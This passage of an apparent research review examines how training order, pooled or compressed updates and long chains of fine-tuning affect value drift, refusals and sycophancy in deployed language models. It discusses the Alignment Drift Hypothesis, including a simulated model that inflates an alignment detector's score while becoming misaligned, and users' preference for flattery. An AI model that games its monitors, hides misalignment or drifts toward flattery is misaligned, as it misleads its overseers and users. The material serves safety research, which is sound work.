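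For example, suppose that data A pull a single weight toward 0 and data B pull it toward 1, both with a curvature of 1. The formula then gives a difference of η² between the two orders. Starting from 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, training on A and then B ends at 0.505, while B and then A ends at 0.495. The weight ends closer to the target of whichever data came last.

A difference in weights may not change behaviour. Sweeney predicts the effect on a third task by multiplying the difference by the gradient of that task's loss, and *Commutator Memory* (2026) likewise defines the order effect as a gap in a held-out loss. The same reasoning applies to a trait such as flattery, if one can write the trait as a smooth function of the weights. Two training orders could produce models that are equally flattering but differ in their willingness to refuse.

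### Longer blocks, larger order effects

Suppose the company's users send data of kind A on odd days and kind B on even days. Swapping the two days of one pair changes the weights by η² times the term in brackets, so swapping all 90 pairs changes them by 90η² times that term. If a laboratory imitates this with six updates that alternate between A and B at thirty times the learning rate, each swapped pair changes the weights by (30η)², or 900η², times that term, and all three pairs change them by 2,700η² times it. The order effect is thirty times as large, although the cumulative learning rate is the same. The increase would be the same if the laboratory kept the small steps but sorted the data into six alternating blocks of thirty updates.

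Adding up the pairs this way is only a first approximation, because it ignores how the loss pulls the weights back between pairs. The single weight above can be calculated exactly. After many alternating blocks of small steps, it swings between two values that depend on the cumulative learning rate of one block.

| Cumulative learning rate per block | Weight after a block of A | Weight after a block of B |
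|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4975 | 0.5025 |
| 0.3 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

With the shortest blocks, the weight stays near 0.5, where training on an even mixture of A and B would take it. Very small updates on finely mixed data therefore behave like training on the average of the data. Making the blocks thirty times as long widens the swing almost exactly thirtyfold, from 0.005 to 0.149. Another tenfold increase in length widens it only about sixfold, because the weight can't move past its targets. At that length, the weight depends almost entirely on the latest block.

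The pooled batches in the running example avoid the thirtyfold increase. Each month contains fifteen days of each kind, so each batch averages them, nearly as the slow process does. The increase appears when a laboratory keeps the kinds apart, for example by picking six typical days and training hard on each.

Slower changes in the data can create an order effect that lowering the learning rate does not remove. If users send only A for three months and only B for the next three, the deployment consists of two long blocks. Each block has a cumulative learning rate of 90η, whether the model covers it in 90 small steps or three large ones. Gradient flow would show the same order effect, so a compressed run that keeps the months in order can reproduce it.

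The formula for calculating order effects becomes less accurate as blocks get longer. Sweeney used it to predict which of two orders would give a lower loss on a third dataset. With one step per block, the prediction was right in 98.1% of cases for instruction tuning and 98.9% for DPO, the preference-training method. With 20 steps per block, it was right in 73.1% and 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate series of 1,020 trials on a Llama model, accuracy fell from 81.5% at 20 steps to 65.3% at 50. Most of these tests trained only 1–2% of the weights. A researcher who suspects an order effect over a month of data will have to run both orders instead of relying on the formula.

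The formula also describes plain gradient steps and leaves out Adam's running average, which covers about ten gradients. A six-update run is shorter than that, so the first month's data would still influence the last step.

### Order and forgetting

Kwapong trained small networks on pairs of image-sorting tasks in both orders. How much a network forgot of task A after learning task B almost exactly matched the difference in A's loss between the two orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. He points out that this is close to true by construction. A network that learns A last ends near its best possible performance on A, so the gap between the orders is the forgetting that B causes when it comes second.

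In a more informative experiment, he tested whether the bracketed term could predict forgetting early. He calculated it during the first 20 of roughly 400 updates on B, using a stored summary of A instead of A's data. When forgetting was slow and the network had learned A well, the early value ranked the runs by their eventual forgetting with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81. In a network that had reached only 78% accuracy, the correlation was −0.12. Such a network still has a large gradient on A, so training on B can raise or lower A's loss immediately, before curvature has any effect.

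Much of the theory assumes that earlier training has converged. The approximation by Watts and colleagues, for example, takes the gradient on old data to be close to zero. That may hold for a model's English but not for a value such as honesty, if alignment training stopped while honesty was still improving. Even the first few updates of a deployment could then shift the model's honesty noticeably, in either direction.

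### Cyclic and random orders in linear models

Theorists have studied order most thoroughly in linear regression, where the model's prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) consider a model that learns a series of regression tasks, training on each until its error on that task is zero. They assume that one set of weights solves all the tasks perfectly, and they define forgetting as the average loss on the tasks the model has already seen.

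With two weights, one can draw the process on a sheet of paper. The weights that solve task A form a line, those that solve task B form another, and the lines cross at the joint solution. Fitting a task moves the model to the nearest point on that task's line. If the lines meet at an angle θ, each fit multiplies the distance to the crossing by cos θ. A model that starts on one line at a distance of 1 and then makes k alternating fits has a squared distance from the other line of

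cos²ᵏθ × sin²θ.

There is no forgetting if the two tasks' lines are perpendicular. After one fit, forgetting is worst when the lines are 45 degrees apart, where it is 0.25. With more fits, the worst case occurs at a smaller angle, and forgetting there falls to 0.035 after ten fits and 0.0037 after a hundred. Repeating the two tasks therefore reduces worst-case forgetting roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of fits.

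Evron and colleagues collect the known limits for any number of tasks. In the table, T is the number of tasks and k is the number of fits. The limits omit constant factors and a factor for the scale of the problem. Tighter upper limits exist for models with few weights.

| Order | Forgetting is at most | Some cases reach at least |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | the smaller of T²/√k and T³/k | T²/k |
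| Random, tasks can repeat | 1/k^¼ | 1/k |
| Random, no repeats | 1/T^¼ | 1/T |

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) proved that forgetting can be catastrophic under an arbitrary order, but not under a cyclic one. The 2025 paper added that a random order also prevents catastrophic forgetting in a long sequence, even if no task repeats. That guarantee is weak, though. For 180 tasks without repeats, 1/T^¼ is 0.27, and reducing it tenfold would take 10,000 times as many tasks.

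Real users do not arrive in random order, and forgetting is not guaranteed to fade in the order they do arrive. If a laboratory shuffles their data, forgetting must eventually fade, so its model may look safer than the deployed one. This is a reason to distrust shuffled runs, but the assumptions behind the guarantee limit how far it applies to values. If some users reward flattery and others reward blunt criticism, no set of weights satisfies everyone. The single weight with targets of 0 and 1 has the same problem, and its swings never fade, however often the blocks repeat.

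Training each task to zero error is also very different from making one small update a day. Evron and colleagues prove that a complete fit is equivalent to a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1 on a modified loss. Their results therefore describe a laboratory that fully fits one block of data after another better than they describe a slow deployment.

### Gaps between exposures

If a company stops updating its model for a month, the weights stay the same. A gap between two exposures to similar data therefore matters only if the model trains on other data in between. Many laboratory runs leave out that other data, so they also leave out the forgetting it would have caused.

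A toy calculation illustrates how much the timing of harmful feedback can matter. Suppose one day of harmful feedback makes a model comply with harmful requests 1 percentage point more often, and each ordinary day removes 2% of the accumulated increase. Six of 180 days are harmful. If one comes at the end of each month, the model finishes 2.2 points above where it started. If all six come in the first week, it finishes 0.2 points above, and if they come in the last week, 6 points. Training on the six harmful days alone also produces a 6-point increase, almost three times the result for evenly spaced days.

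Pooling each month into one update gives 1.7 points regardless of where in the month the harmful day falls. The real figure would be 1.2 if the harmful day came first in every month and 2.2 if it came last. In this example, the pooled run is still a much better approximation than a run that omits the ordinary days.

In *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), a language model sometimes regained what it had lost before it saw the relevant data again, whereas the calculation assumes that other data only wear the change away. The model, Pythia-1B, has a billion parameters and was fine-tuned on 100 documents, one after another, in the same order five times. After the model left a document, its loss on that document rose, as expected, but then began to fall shortly before the document came round again, while the model was still training on others. The paper calls this anticipatory recovery. It occurred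 for all the documents, but only in models with enough capacity.

The model cannot look ahead in the training data, so one possible explanation is that the documents just before a given one in the cycle push the weights back toward the region where the model learned it last time. Whatever the cause, the recovery depends on a repeating order. A deployment may also have regular cycles, such as invoices at the end of each month, and shuffling the data would destroy them. Tests on a very small model might also miss the recovery, because the model could lack the capacity for it. However, users never repeat conversations word for word in a fixed sequence. The experiment also measured how well the model predicted the documents, so it is unclear whether refusals would recover in the same way.

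### Losing alignment and relearning it

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied what happens when a model learns a value, loses it and is trained on it again. They took base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, of which only Qwen had prior safety training, and first gave them basic instruction training. In the safety experiment, they fine-tuned the models on safe answers to harmful requests, then on unsafe answers. The models' safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the training on safe answers had lasted. Models that had learned emergent misalignment similarly lost most of it after a few updates on harmless answers.

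Their theory divides each change in alignment into a driving force, which comes from the training data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current answers. Let p be the probability that an answer is aligned. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound force is

−p × (concentration of aligned answers) + (1 − p) × (concentration of misaligned answers).

Concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words. It is 1 if aligned answers always begin with the same word and 0.1 if ten first words are equally likely. A model that has learned a single stock refusal should therefore be pulled back harder than one that refuses in many ways.

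The experiments matched this prediction. Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers, from a fixed template to a wide mix of styles. The models started with equal safety scores, but those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. In a deployment, the ordinary conversations between two safety updates could therefore do more damage to some models than to others with the same refusal rate.

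The researchers then trained the models on the first-stage data again. They began this third stage at a checkpoint where the alignment score was close to its original level, so the models appeared to have lost everything they had learned. The longer a model had trained in the first stage, the faster it relearned. The effect appeared for safe answers, emergent misalignment, and positive and negative film reviews. A model that had been misaligned and then repaired needed only a few harmful updates to become misaligned again.

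If manipulative users shift a deployed model's values in March, corrections restore them in April, and similar users return in July, the July shift could be much faster than the March one. A laboratory that shuffled the data from the whole period would mix the attacks with the corrections, so its model would never drift and then recover. A laboratory also could not predict the July shift by starting from the original release, even if the repaired model had the same scores.

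Huang and colleagues call their experiments consistency evidence because they cannot measure the two forces directly in a large model. Their theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and its formula leaves out terms in η². Large steps could therefore make the formula inaccurate even if the laboratory kept the data in order.

### What a model learned last

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a longer-lasting effect of earlier training. They made six copies of a partly trained language model with about a billion parameters and trained each on a further 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics, or harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe replies. They then gave all six the same instruction training, which included refusals. Afterward, the six models scored within about one point of each other on refusals, general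 ability and following instructions.

The same DPO training for helpfulness then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. In another test, two copies were trained by reinforcement learning to find greatest common divisors. They reached similar accuracy, 59.4% and 58.7%, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. Since their accuracy was so close, the difference in refusal cannot come from one copy having learned more arithmetic.

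Lu and colleagues also trained two copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The table shows by how many percentage points DPO later lowered each copy's refusal rate on three sets of harmful or apparently harmful requests.

| Test | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 34.8 | 50.7 |

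On average, putting the safety text last saved 15 points. The two copies were trained on the same text and went through the same later training, so this is the section's clearest evidence that order alone can affect a trait safety researchers care about.

Extra mathematics or filtered web text gave no protection, and text about ethical norms gave almost none overall. The protection also shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of the earlier pretraining, from 9.1 points at about 1% to 3.0 points at 0.1% (with wide variation between runs) and 0.5 points at about 0.01%. Modern models train on trillions of tokens, so a short final phase may have little effect on them.

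The protected copy had kept a habit of refusing requests, more than it had kept a better judgment of harm. It also refused more harmless requests than the other copy did, and a classifier that rated the harm in the models' answers found at most a weak difference between the two. Lowering the DPO learning rate to two fifths of its original value reduced the loss of refusals in both copies, but the gap between them remained. The imprint therefore appears at more than one step size, although this 2.5-fold range is narrow compared with thirtyfold compression.

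A compressed run should therefore start from the exact checkpoint that the company deployed. The imprint is in the weights, so every run from that checkpoint starts with it, whatever data order the laboratory uses afterwards. A substitute model with matching test scores may not have it.

### Helpful first or harmless first

The order of two alignment goals can matter even when the overall score hardly changes. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to be helpful and harmless, one goal after the other. Because the goals conflict, ordinary DPO on harmlessness alone raised the share of harmless answers from 46.7% to 90.4% but lowered the helpfulness score from 50.0 to 35.9. OrthAlign is designed to avoid this loss by restricting the second stage to directions in the weights that matter little for the first goal.

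| Order with OrthAlign | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful | 88.1 | 71.1 | 79.6 |
| Helpful, then harmless | 92.7 | 61.9 | 77.3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to training order. Their average scores support this, but the separate scores support it less well. Harmlessness and helpfulness each scored higher when they came last, by 4.6 and 9.3 points respectively. The paper gives no margins of error for this comparison, so some of the difference could be chance, but it is in the direction that the order calculation predicts. A laboratory that checked only the average would report that order made little difference and miss a considerable shift between the two goals.

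### When to replay old data

The timing of replay also matters. A company might mix a little old data into each daily update, while a laboratory adds the same amount in one block at the end. The laboratory would then be testing its model right after training it on old data, so that model would probably seem to have drifted less than the deployed one.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested how the benefit of replay depends on a model's earlier training data. They trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and a small amount of target data (mathematics, code or instructions). When all the target data came in the final stage, replaying general text in that stage improved performance even on the target. Replay no longer helped, and sometimes did harm, when three quarters of the code had come earlier.

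Moving some target data earlier, in addition to replay, helped in two of the three cases. It raised efficiency from 2.06 to 4.80 times the baseline for instructions and from 1.85 to 2.49 times for mathematics. For code, efficiency was 1.53 times the baseline either way. These figures measure how well the models predicted target text. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on how the timing of replay affects refusals or honesty.

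Kotha and Liang also found that the learning-rate schedule had a large effect on how much a model gained from its last data. In their mathematics experiment, lowering the rate only over the final tenth of training made the target data about 28 times as effective as lowering it throughout. A compressed run can easily change the weight of each month accidentally. If the rate falls evenly from full to one sixth over six monthly updates, the first month counts six times as much as the last. A deployment with a constant rate gives each month equal weight, so a compressed run meant to mimic it should do the same.

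### What survives pooling and shuffling

If a laboratory keeps the data in sequence and takes small enough steps, it should reproduce every order effect that gradient flow would show. These include the influence of the latest phase, forgetting between exposures and, if the theory of Huang and colleagues is right, faster relearning. All of them depend on how much training each phase contains, and a few large steps can replace many small ones if they stay accurate. But six updates can represent at most six phases, so a deployment in which the data change direction every week needs more than six, even if its loss is smooth.

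Pooling data by month preserves the order of the months but discards the order within each month. At very low learning rates this loss matters little, because the model responds mostly to the average of the days' data. It becomes a problem when a month contains enough training to move the model one way and back again. For example, an attack in the first week and a correction in the third merge into one update in which they partly cancel, so the model never develops the hidden readiness to relearn what the attack taught that it would have had if it had been attacked and then repaired.

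Shuffling the whole half-year of data removes more of the original order, because each batch then contains data from every month. The laboratory's model adapts to the average user over the whole period, while the deployed model leans toward users from the last few weeks. Of the effects described here, only that of training before deployment is sure to survive shuffling, since it is already in the starting weights.

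A laboratory can check whether pooling is safe without running all 180 updates. It can train on the days of the month with the most varied data, forward in one run and backward in another, at the deployment's learning rate, which takes 60 small updates. If refusals, honesty and flattery each differ no more between the two runs than between repeats with the same order, pooling that month's data is probably harmless. To test whether shuffling the months would matter, the laboratory can run the six monthly batches forward and backward, which takes only twelve updates. But each batch is a large step, so this test can also pick up differences that a slow run would not have.

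## Whether drift accumulates, cancels or levels off over many updates

A laboratory that keeps its data in order still has to decide how far to extrapolate. Suppose six small updates lower a model's refusal rate by 2 percentage points. After 180 such updates, the total drop could be 60 points if successive changes add up, 11 if they partly cancel, or about 4 if they level off.

Suppose each update shifts a trait by 0.2 units. In steady drift, every shift goes the same way, so the total grows in proportion to the number of updates. In a random walk, each shift is equally likely to go up or down, so most of the movement cancels and the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of updates. Drift can also be opposed by a pull toward the starting value. If every update adds 0.2 units but also removes 10% of the distance covered so far, the trait levels off at 2 units,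 where the loss equals the gain.

| Updates | Steady drift | Random walk (typical distance) | Drift with a 10% pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 2 |

An experiment with a single update cannot show whether drift accumulates, cancels or levels off, because all three patterns begin with the same shift. Six updates can separate them in principle, but about one random walk in 32 moves in the same direction all six times and looks exactly like steady drift. Even after 100 updates, a random walk has typically moved as far from the starting value as drift with a pull back toward it. Repeating the run would help distinguish these two, because random walks end on both sides of the starting value, while drift with a pull back ends near +2 every time.

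In a real deployment, the pull could come from replay, from a penalty on departing from the original model, or from developers who correct each version before releasing it. The pull stops if its source is removed. If it weakens from 10% to 1% per update, the trait starts drifting again and levels off at 20 instead of 2.

### Compressing each pattern

Compressing 180 updates into six that are thirty times as large makes each one shift the trait by 6 units instead of 0.2. This reproduces steady drift correctly, since the total is 36 units either way. But it exaggerates a random walk, which typically ends 2.7 units from its start after 180 small updates and 14.7 units away after six large ones. Pooling the data solves this problem, as it does for gradient noise.

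A pull back toward the starting value is harder to compress. If the pull comes from the loss itself, raising the learning rate thirtyfold increases it from 10% to 300% per update. The trait then overshoots further each time, going to 6, −6, 18, −30, 66 and −126, whereas the slow process settles at 2. Large steps cause this instability in steep directions of the loss.

If the pull comes from the developers, the laboratory can instead go wrong by making too few corrections. Suppose the company removes a tenth of the existing drift with every daily update, and the laboratory copies this by removing a tenth with each of its six updates. The laboratory's model ends with 28 units of drift, fourteen times too much, because it has had six corrections instead of 180.

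### Seven rounds of learning

In the seven-task experiment of October 2026, Wu also measured how successive rounds of training combine. The model has 125 billion parameters, not counting a large lookup table with entries for sequences of two or three tokens. It learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, from Northern Sami to Amharic, with 125 updates per language. After each round, Wu recorded the model's internal representations (the lists of numbers from which it calculates its next token) of 128 mathematics and 64 programming problems that were not in the training data.

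Wu trained the model in three ways. One changed only the lookup table. Another trained a single set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, throughout all seven rounds. The last trained a new adapter in each round and merged it into the weights before the next. To find out whether the rounds added up or cancelled, Wu calculated the ratio

R = (distance from the original representations after round 7)² / (sum of the squared distances moved in each round).

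If two rounds change a representation by a and b, the squared length of the total change is

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2a·b.

The last term is positive if the two changes point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they oppose each other. Seven equal changes in the same direction would therefore give R = 7. Seven changes at right angles to one another would give R = 1, and a random walk in many dimensions produces roughly this pattern. A value below 1 means the rounds partly undid one another.

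The table gives drift as a percentage of the size of the original representations. The fourth column, calculated from Wu's figures, shows the drift that the same seven changes would have produced if they had been at right angles to each other.

| Trained part and test problems | Drift after round 1 | Drift after round 7 | Round 7 if at right angles | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, mathematics | 25% | 26% | 69% | 0.145 |
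| Lookup table, code | 13% | 15% | 35% | 0.190 |
| One adapter, mathematics | 46% | 97% | 130% | 0.559 |
| One adapter, code | 25% | 39% | 62% | 0.392 |
| Merged adapters, mathematics | 45% | 64% | 101% | 0.405 |
| Merged adapters, code | 25% | 35% | 55% | 0.405 |

All six ratios are below 1, so adding up the drift from separate rounds would overestimate the total in every case. The cancellation was strongest for the lookup table. Its ratio on mathematics is almost exactly one seventh, so after seven rounds the representations were about as far from the original as a typical single round moved them.

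Drift can keep growing even when updates partly cancel. With one continuing adapter, drift on code grew in every round although R was only 0.392. Drift can also level off without any cancellation. In the example with the 10% pull back, R is 19 after 100 updates because the changes all go the same way and merely get smaller. Predicting round 70 therefore requires the drift after each round as well as the ratio, and seven rounds are few for such a prediction. With merged adapters, drift on mathematics reached 76% in round 5 and then fell to 64%, so a study that stopped two rounds earlier would have suggested faster growth.

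The ratio also compares whole rounds, so it doesn't show whether the 125 updates within a round added up or cancelled out. A laboratory replacing many updates with one would need to know this. Wu used one order of languages and one random seed.

More importantly for the study of values, representations can change a great deal without behaviour getting worse. With merged adapters, representations drifted by 64% on mathematics while the share of problems solved rose from 55% to 73%. With one continuing adapter, representations drifted by 97% and the share of problems solved fell to 25%. Much of the rise and the fall in problems solved came from whether the model finished its answers in a readable format.

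Drift on general problems also did not predict how much the model forgot of the languages it had learned. Changing only the lookup table caused the least general drift but about as much forgetting as one continuing adapter. Forgetting was correlated with drift on the languages' own test questions (rank correlation 0.85). By analogy, a researcher interested in refusals should measure drift on harmful requests, since the refusal rate could fall while drift on mathematics stays level.

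In a follow-up, Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, tested a much longer chain, with 35,000 consecutive writes to the lookup table. These writes are not gradient updates. A small trained network reads new text and proposes a value for each table entry the text uses, and the entry's stored change becomes

new change = (1 − w) × old change + w × proposed value,

where w lies between 0 and 1 (the formula simplifies an average over several proposals). Each write thus removes a share of the earlier change, much like the 10% pull back. The chain remained numerically stable. But general drift reached 32.8%, compared with 20.75% in the earlier study, and most of it entered through eight entries that every training example used. Those entries had grown to between 4 and 12 times their original size, because the rule keeps an entry near the proposed values without limiting how large those values are. Part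 of the stability also came from learning little, since the model answered slightly fewer test questions correctly after the writes than before.

### Drift that follows the dose

A company might update its model heavily in some months and hardly at all in others. If drift depends on how much the updates write into the model, a laboratory should match that amount and can ignore how much time passes. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found drift of this kind in a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, though in a quantity very different from values.

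Liu and colleagues' model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights. Ordinary storage leaves the gaps between neighbouring stored values unused. The researchers write new facts into the model by moving weights within these gaps, so that rounding still gives the original codes. As the room in the gaps runs out, they round the changed weights to new codes and calculate new scales, a step they call consolidation. The largest weight in a block determines the block's scale, so the scale grows if training pushes that weight further from zero.

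In a sequence of twenty tasks with nine consolidations, the average scale grew by 4.3% at the first consolidation and by 2.4% at the ninth. It grew by 33% in total and did not reach an equilibrium. The model also learned less from each new task, so growth may have slowed either because the model was settling over time or because less was being written.

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues compared nine training set-ups at their first consolidation. The set-ups differed in how much they wrote, and across them

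growth of the scale in percent ≈ 7.33 × average displacement + 0.63,

where displacement is how far a weight moved as a share of the room it had. The correlation was 0.991. A consolidation after no writing at all changes nothing, so the true curve must bend down to zero at very small displacements. The set-ups used four learning rates, and one line fitted them all, which suggests that the rate mattered only through how far it moved the weights.

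This result favours matching a compressed run to the original by dose rather than by number of consolidations. A forecast based on the number of consolidations would have compounded the initial 4.3% nine times and predicted growth of 46%, well above the actual 33%. For values, the equivalent would be to train the laboratory's model until its weights had moved as far as the deployed model's, however many updates that took.

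The comparison does not show that one large dose equals many small ones, because each of the nine set-ups was measured only once, after its first consolidation. The size of a storage scale also does not indicate whether a model lies or refuses. Joshi and colleagues found that runs with very different amounts of forgetting had moved the weights about equally far, so the distance the weights move is a poor measure of dose even for some abilities.

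Different abilities can also change in different ways over the same chain of updates. Liu and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion parameters six sets of 500 facts. Its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell from 67.7% to 59.5% after the first set and to 54.0% by the sixth. Multiplying the first loss by six would have predicted a drop of 49 points instead of about 14. On an easy science test, the score fell only 0.2 points after the first set, and after the fourth it was no lower than at the start, but it was 4 points down by the end. Each test had 600 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the late decline on the science test is less certain than the early one on HellaSwag. A laboratory that extrapolated from the first set alone would probably have overestimated the loss on HellaSwag and missed the one on the science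 test.

### Safety over successive harmless tasks

Most evidence on safety comes from a single round of fine-tuning. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), fine-tuning Llama 2 and Mistral on mathematics, film-review sentiment or code made each model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests above 52%, even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with safety. If one round does this much damage, later rounds have less safety left to remove. The success rate must eventually level off because it cannot exceed 100%, so levelling off would not show that anything was restoring the model's safety.

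Within a single run, damage to a model's safety appears to accumulate. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that harmful requests succeeded more often as models made more passes through their training data. On harmful data, the success rate for a Llama model rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes. On mathematics and code, it also rose steadily, but by less. Repeating one dataset differs from learning from new users each month, though, because every pass pushes the model toward the same answers.

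The damage also doesn't look like a random walk of the weights. Springer and colleagues calculated that if only a few directions in the weights affected alignment, most random updates would largely miss them, so serious damage should be rare. The studies they review instead found damage that was common, fast and dependent on the task. Ordinary training data must therefore push on safety systematically, at least at first. That push could produce steady drift, but the drift would level off if an opposing pull came to balance it.

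Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that training models on a sequence of harmless tasks from different fields weakened their refusals, truthfulness and common sense. The examples with the largest gradients did the most damage and moved the models back toward the pretrained distribution. Leaving those examples out preserved much more of the alignment, whatever the order of the tasks. If drift leads toward the pretrained model, it might level off there. That would offer little reassurance, since a pretrained model has not learned to refuse harmful requests.

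A personalised assistant would learn from one user's tasks in turn. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, imitated this with three models of about a billion parameters each. The models learned to classify central-bank statements, then answer school science questions, then solve arithmetic problems, with 500 examples and about 32 updates per task. The researchers repeated everything with three random seeds and also ran the tasks in reverse order. The table gives the average KL divergence between each model's next-token predictions and the original model's on fixed reference questions.

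| Model | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic | Final, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.02 | 3.68 | 8.02 | 7.45 |
| Qwen | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.27 | 3.36 |
| Llama | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.80 | 3.17 |

Qwen and Llama would have seemed stable after two tasks, but the third increased Llama's divergence almost sixfold and Qwen's almost ninefold. Arithmetic caused the largest increase whether it came first or last, so a task's content mattered more than its position in the chain. The number of rounds is therefore a poor basis for extrapolation, because a chain can look stable until it reaches an unusual task.

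Paula and colleagues did not measure values, and some of the jump may come from a change of format. The arithmetic examples contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to answer immediately instead of starting with an explanation. That change would produce a large divergence in next-token predictions. All three models also became worse at arithmetic after training on it, which is consistent with their having learned to skip the explanation.

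Paula and colleagues selected their tasks from TRACE, a benchmark of eight datasets for sequential training that also measures changes in safety. Even all eight tasks would be few compared with 180 daily updates. Nobody seems to have published a study that runs a hundred or more harmless fine-tuning jobs in sequence, tests refusals and honesty repeatedly along the way, and controls for the order of the jobs.

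### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Because there are no long chains of updates to study, the case for steady value drift rests mostly on theory. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which is that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications. They hypothesize that this happens even if developers select for apparent alignment at every step, as long as the developers' tests are unreliable and stay the same.

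The argument that drift accumulates starts with an analogy to entropy. A warm pot in a cold room cools because heat has far more ways to spread through the room than to stay in the pot. Alignment is likewise a specific state, and random changes to a system are more likely to take it out of that state than to keep it there. Developers can counter this by removing systems that fail their tests, but this may become less effective over time. A model that trains for long enough against a fixed reward model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, for instance by using words that happen to score well. Drift could similarly lead systems into misaligned behavior that a fixed set of alignment tests misses.

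Clymer and colleagues also give the main objection. If developers correct every misaligned system they detect, a system can drift only into misalignment that remains hidden. But hidden misalignment, which requires a system to hold unwanted goals while passing every test, is also a specific state, so random change should disrupt it as readily as it disrupts alignment. For the hypothesis to hold, something must make drift into hidden misalignment more likely than drift out of it. One possible cause is that many different goals could give a system a reason to appear aligned, while few goals count as aligned. As far as the authors know, no one has tested this.

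Another difficulty, which a reader raised in a comment on the post, is that undoing fine-tuning should return a language model toward its pretrained behaviour, which would probably be bad and incoherent rather than directed at a hidden goal. The finding by Bach and colleagues about high-gradient examples also suggests this. But further training can also produce broad harmful behaviour that differs considerably from the pretrained model's, as emergent misalignment shows.

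To estimate how fast such drift might be, Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 AI agents. All start aligned, but they differ in how likely they are to drift and how easily developers can detect it. Selection gradually removes the agents that drift quickly, so after t steps the average remaining agent takes a time proportional to t to drift. The rate of drift is then proportional to 1/t, and adding it up over time gives

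total drift ≈ c × log t,

where c depends on the starting population. The fall in alignment from step 10 to step 100 is therefore about as large as the fall from step 100 to step 1,000. This drift never quite levels off, but it becomes very slow. A laboratory that ran six selection steps would see about a third of the decline that appears after 180, whereas under steady drift it would see a thirtieth.

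How much misalignment builds up depends heavily on the constant c. If many agents hardly drift, selection soon leaves mostly those, but if such agents are rare, much more misalignment builds up before the population's drift slows. The simulation also selects among many agents, while the company in the running example keeps updating one model.

Their other simulation is closer to that case. It uses gradient descent to train a model with four parameters, one of which inflates an alignment detector's score. Whenever the detector reports misalignment, the gradient makes the model more aligned but also makes the detector slightly less reliable. The model can end up more than half misaligned while the detector still reports full alignment. The detector provides the pull back described in the earlier example, and every correction weakens it. A compressed run with few corrections could therefore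 level off where a long deployment would not. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. Such a penalty might exist in practice if the detector relies on representations that the model also needs for its work.

Evidence from real models gives the hypothesis little support so far. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model not trained for honesty or harmlessness, should have been especially likely to drift, yet its written reasoning appears mostly benign. Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents but might hold for more capable ones.

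They also ran a small test of whether models drift when nothing selects for alignment. They fine-tuned Llama 70B and GPT-4o-mini, then gave them dilemmas written as emails, such as whether to mislead legislators about a proposed off-switch for AI systems. Llama hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, and if its run had stopped at the peak, the result would have looked like the start of steady drift. The researchers do not know why the two models differed and call the results inconclusive.

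## Drift that depends on the system's own earlier behaviour

A laboratory could know exactly how 180 updates combine and still get the drift wrong, because a deployed model helps produce its own training data. Each update changes the assistant's answers, and users' reactions to those answers become the data for the next update. A fixed record of conversations lacks this loop, because the next batch stays the same however far the laboratory's model drifts.

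An agent's earlier actions can also affect its later behaviour by changing its environment. If a coding agent repairs a program badly, it has to work with the bad repair in later tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls this agentic accumulation. In its tests, agents that learned as they worked did better than an unchanged model, whether they learned through fine-tuning or by keeping a written playbook, but they still succeeded less often as the chain of tasks grew longer.

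### A slight preference over many rounds

Suppose an assistant flatters the user in half of its answers. The company shows users two answers to each question and trains the model on the ones they choose. When one answer flatters and the other is plain, users choose the flattering one 55% of the time. If the model learns to flatter exactly as often as the chosen answers do, its share of flattering answers, p, becomes

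new p = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.55 = p + 0.1 × p(1 − p).

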